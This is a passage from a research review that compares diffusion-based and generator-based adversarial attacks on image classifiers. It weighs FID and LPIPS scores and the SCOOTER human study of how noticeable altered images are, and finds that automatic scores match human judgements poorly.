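| VGG-19 | GAP, per photograph | 71.8 | 60.2 | 108.0 | 0.164 |
| VGG-19 | CDA | 58.8 | 48.6 | 131.8 | 0.174 |
| VGG-19 | BIA | 55.7 | 38.6 | 200.3 | 0.252 |
| VGG-19 | BIA with DA | 53.1 | 33.1 | 246.0 | 0.247 |
| VGG-19 | BIA with RN | 50.2 | 28.6 | 246.7 | 0.275 |
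| VGG-19 | DiffAttack | 38.2 | 29.7 | 63.9 | 0.150 |
| ResNet-50 | GAP, universal | 69.1 | 55.3 | 89.7 | 0.248 |
| ResNet-50 | GAP, per photograph | 65.8 | 55.6 | 102.6 | 0.147 |
| ResNet-50 | TSAA | 64.7 | 52.0 | 105.6 | 0.261 |
| ResNet-50 | DiffAttack | 39.2 | 31.0 | 62.6 | 0.137 |

DiffAttack has the best FID and LPIPS for both surrogates, but its lead is much larger on FID. With VGG-19, DiffAttack adds 6 points to the FID of the unaltered photographs, while the generators add 43 to 189, or 7 to 31 times as much. Their LPIPS distances are only 1.1 to 1.8 times DiffAttack's. With ResNet-50, the per-photograph version of GAP is almost level with DiffAttack on LPIPS but 40 points behind on FID.

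In the failed version of DiffAttack, which inverted photographs halfway to noise, the images visibly lost their structure. Its FID was 97.9, slightly better than the 102.6 for GAP's per-photograph version, but its LPIPS was 0.372, two and a half times GAP's. GAP's images are therefore about as damaged as these when measured by FID, but much less damaged when measured by LPIPS.

One reason may be that FID depends on Inception. Among the six generator attacks on VGG-19, FID tends to rise as Inception v3's accuracy falls. But DiffAttack also fools Inception v3 about 70% of the time, and its FID stays close to that of the unaltered photographs, so mislabelling alone doesn't raise FID. A generator may shift Inception's features in a similar direction in every photograph, which raises FID sharply, while DiffAttack's changes vary from picture to picture. Chen and colleagues didn't test this. GAP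 adds the same pattern to every photograph yet has the lowest FID of the six, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

The attacks also worked under different limits. The generators could change each pixel value by at most 10/255, the setting in their original papers. Chen and colleagues also tried 16/255, but say that it distorted the pictures badly and gave a very high FID. DiffAttack has no limit on how much it changes pixels. This probably helps it fool other classifiers, so its lead in transfer isn't due only to its use of a diffusion model. TSAA normally changes only a few pixels, but the researchers let it alter the whole picture.

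DiffAttack's advantage in transferring to other models also depends on which model is attacked. Built on VGG-19, the RN variant of BIA reduced MobileNet-v2's accuracy to 5.8% and ResNet-50's to 14.7%, compared with 19.4% and 21.1% for DiffAttack. But the four transformers correctly labelled an average of 77% of BIA's images, compared with 48% of DiffAttack's.

DiffAttack's images probably look better than the generators' images, since their FID and LPIPS scores are both better in every case. It is unclear how much better they look, because the comparison involved no human judges.

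### What people noticed

SCOOTER (Fazlija et al.) is the largest human test of unrestricted attacks, with ratings from 346 people. Each participant first had to pass a test for colour blindness and pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Participants then rated 50 untouched ImageNet photographs and 50 pictures from one attack on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The pictures appeared one at a time in random order, with six attention checks mixed in.

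Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the average ratings of real and altered pictures differ by more than a set margin. An attack counts as imperceptible only if the data rule that out. An ordinary significance test would not establish whether an attack is imperceptible, since it may find no difference only because too few people took part.

They derived the margin from the ratings by drawing 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of their first three experiments. In the most variable experiment, the average rating for untouched photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11 between groups, or about 0.2 on either side of the overall average of 0.92. A difference of up to 0.2 could therefore come from the choice of raters alone.

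The target classifier was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, and participants rated only pictures that fooled it. The SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool attacks change colours. AdvPP is the attack by Zhang and colleagues that multiplies two probability distributions.

| Attack | Type | Success rate (%) | Rating of altered pictures | Rating of real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
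| SemanticAdv | Colour | 14.2 | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Colour | 30.8 | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | 92.2 | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2 | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1 | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8 | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

No attack came close to passing. Even AdvPP's difference of 1.11 is more than five times the margin. The diffusion attacks did better than the colour attacks on average, but SemanticAdv, which shifts the hue and saturation of the whole picture, beat DiffAttack and did about as well as ACA.

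People who saw AdvPP's or ACA's pictures also trusted the real photographs less and took about four minutes longer to finish the study. Fazlija and colleagues reasonably treat this as a further sign that those pictures were harder to tell from real ones.

DiffAttack mostly altered edges in the background, and sometimes made textures too smooth or damaged written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed parts of the background. ACA often produced a new picture that only vaguely resembled the photograph, with an abstract-looking object in front of a sparse background. This supports the earlier suspicion that ACA succeeds partly because some of its images no longer show the original subject.

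AdvPP got a good rating, but the attack rarely worked. It altered 2,966 photographs and fooled the victim classifier with only 241, so people rated only those for which a slight change was enough. In a seventh study, GA-DMI-FSA, a transfer attack without a diffusion model, got the same average rating as AdvPP (−0.52) and succeeded on 3.6% of the photographs. It failed the equivalence test too.

### Do automatic scores agree with people?

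Stein and colleagues recommended replacing the Inception network with a newer one, DINOv2, because its scores matched human judgements of generated pictures better. Fazlija and colleagues did so, and the DINOv2 distances ranked the six attacks in exactly the opposite order to people's ratings of the altered pictures. Natural Color Fool had the best distance (147) but the worst ratings, while AdvPP had the worst distance (1,865) but the best ratings.

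Set size may explain much of the reversal. Such distances tend to be larger for smaller sets, and the researchers used every successful picture, roughly 2,700 for Natural Color Fool and 241 for AdvPP. Rerunning the comparison with 241 pictures from each attack would show how much of the reversal remains.

Scores for single pictures avoid this problem, but they also matched human ratings poorly. Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 of them, including LPIPS and SSIM, with the average human rating of each picture. The best score, TOPIQ, had a correlation of 0.27 with the ratings on DiffAttack's pictures, 0.14 on ACA's and 0.10 on AdvPP's, where 1 would mean that both ranked the pictures in the same order. LPIPS did no better on any of the three, so the small LPIPS differences between DiffAttack and the perturbation generators are weak evidence of what a viewer would notice.

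The researchers also tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a cheaper judge. It flagged 89% of DiffAttack's pictures and 61% of ACA's, but only 29% of AdvPP's.

### What the human study left out

SCOOTER didn't test any GAN attacks, whether latent searches or perturbation generators. Its definition also excludes images made from scratch. The results therefore don't apply directly to AdvDiff or NatADiff, and they don't show whether images from diffusion attacks look better than those from GAN attacks.

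The choice of classifier probably made the images look worse. Fazlija and colleagues chose an adversarially trained classifier as a demanding test because an attack has to change a photograph more to fool one. Images made against an ordinary classifier may be harder to spot, but people might still notice them, since they usually spotted the altered image in Zhang and colleagues' side-by-side test on an ordinary ResNet-50.

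Participants may have told some altered pictures from untouched ones by their resolution, because the untouched photographs kept their original dimensions while DiffAttack's pictures were 224 by 224 pixels and AdvPP's were 256 by 256. Photographs put through the same resizing and autoencoder without an attack would have been a useful control. Participants also knew that some pictures were altered and spent six to eight seconds on each, so a casual viewer would probably notice less.

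The study also didn't ask what each picture showed. A flawless picture of the wrong object could have received +2, so the ratings can't show whether any labels flipped.

A direct comparison would need people to look at four sets of pictures, from a GAN and a diffusion model, each with and without an attack. They would name the object in each picture and then judge whether the picture looks real. The drop in each generator's ratings under attack would measure the damage done by the attack separately from the generator's quality. The nearest existing test is the small study of Adv-Diffusion's faces, which included a GAN attack.
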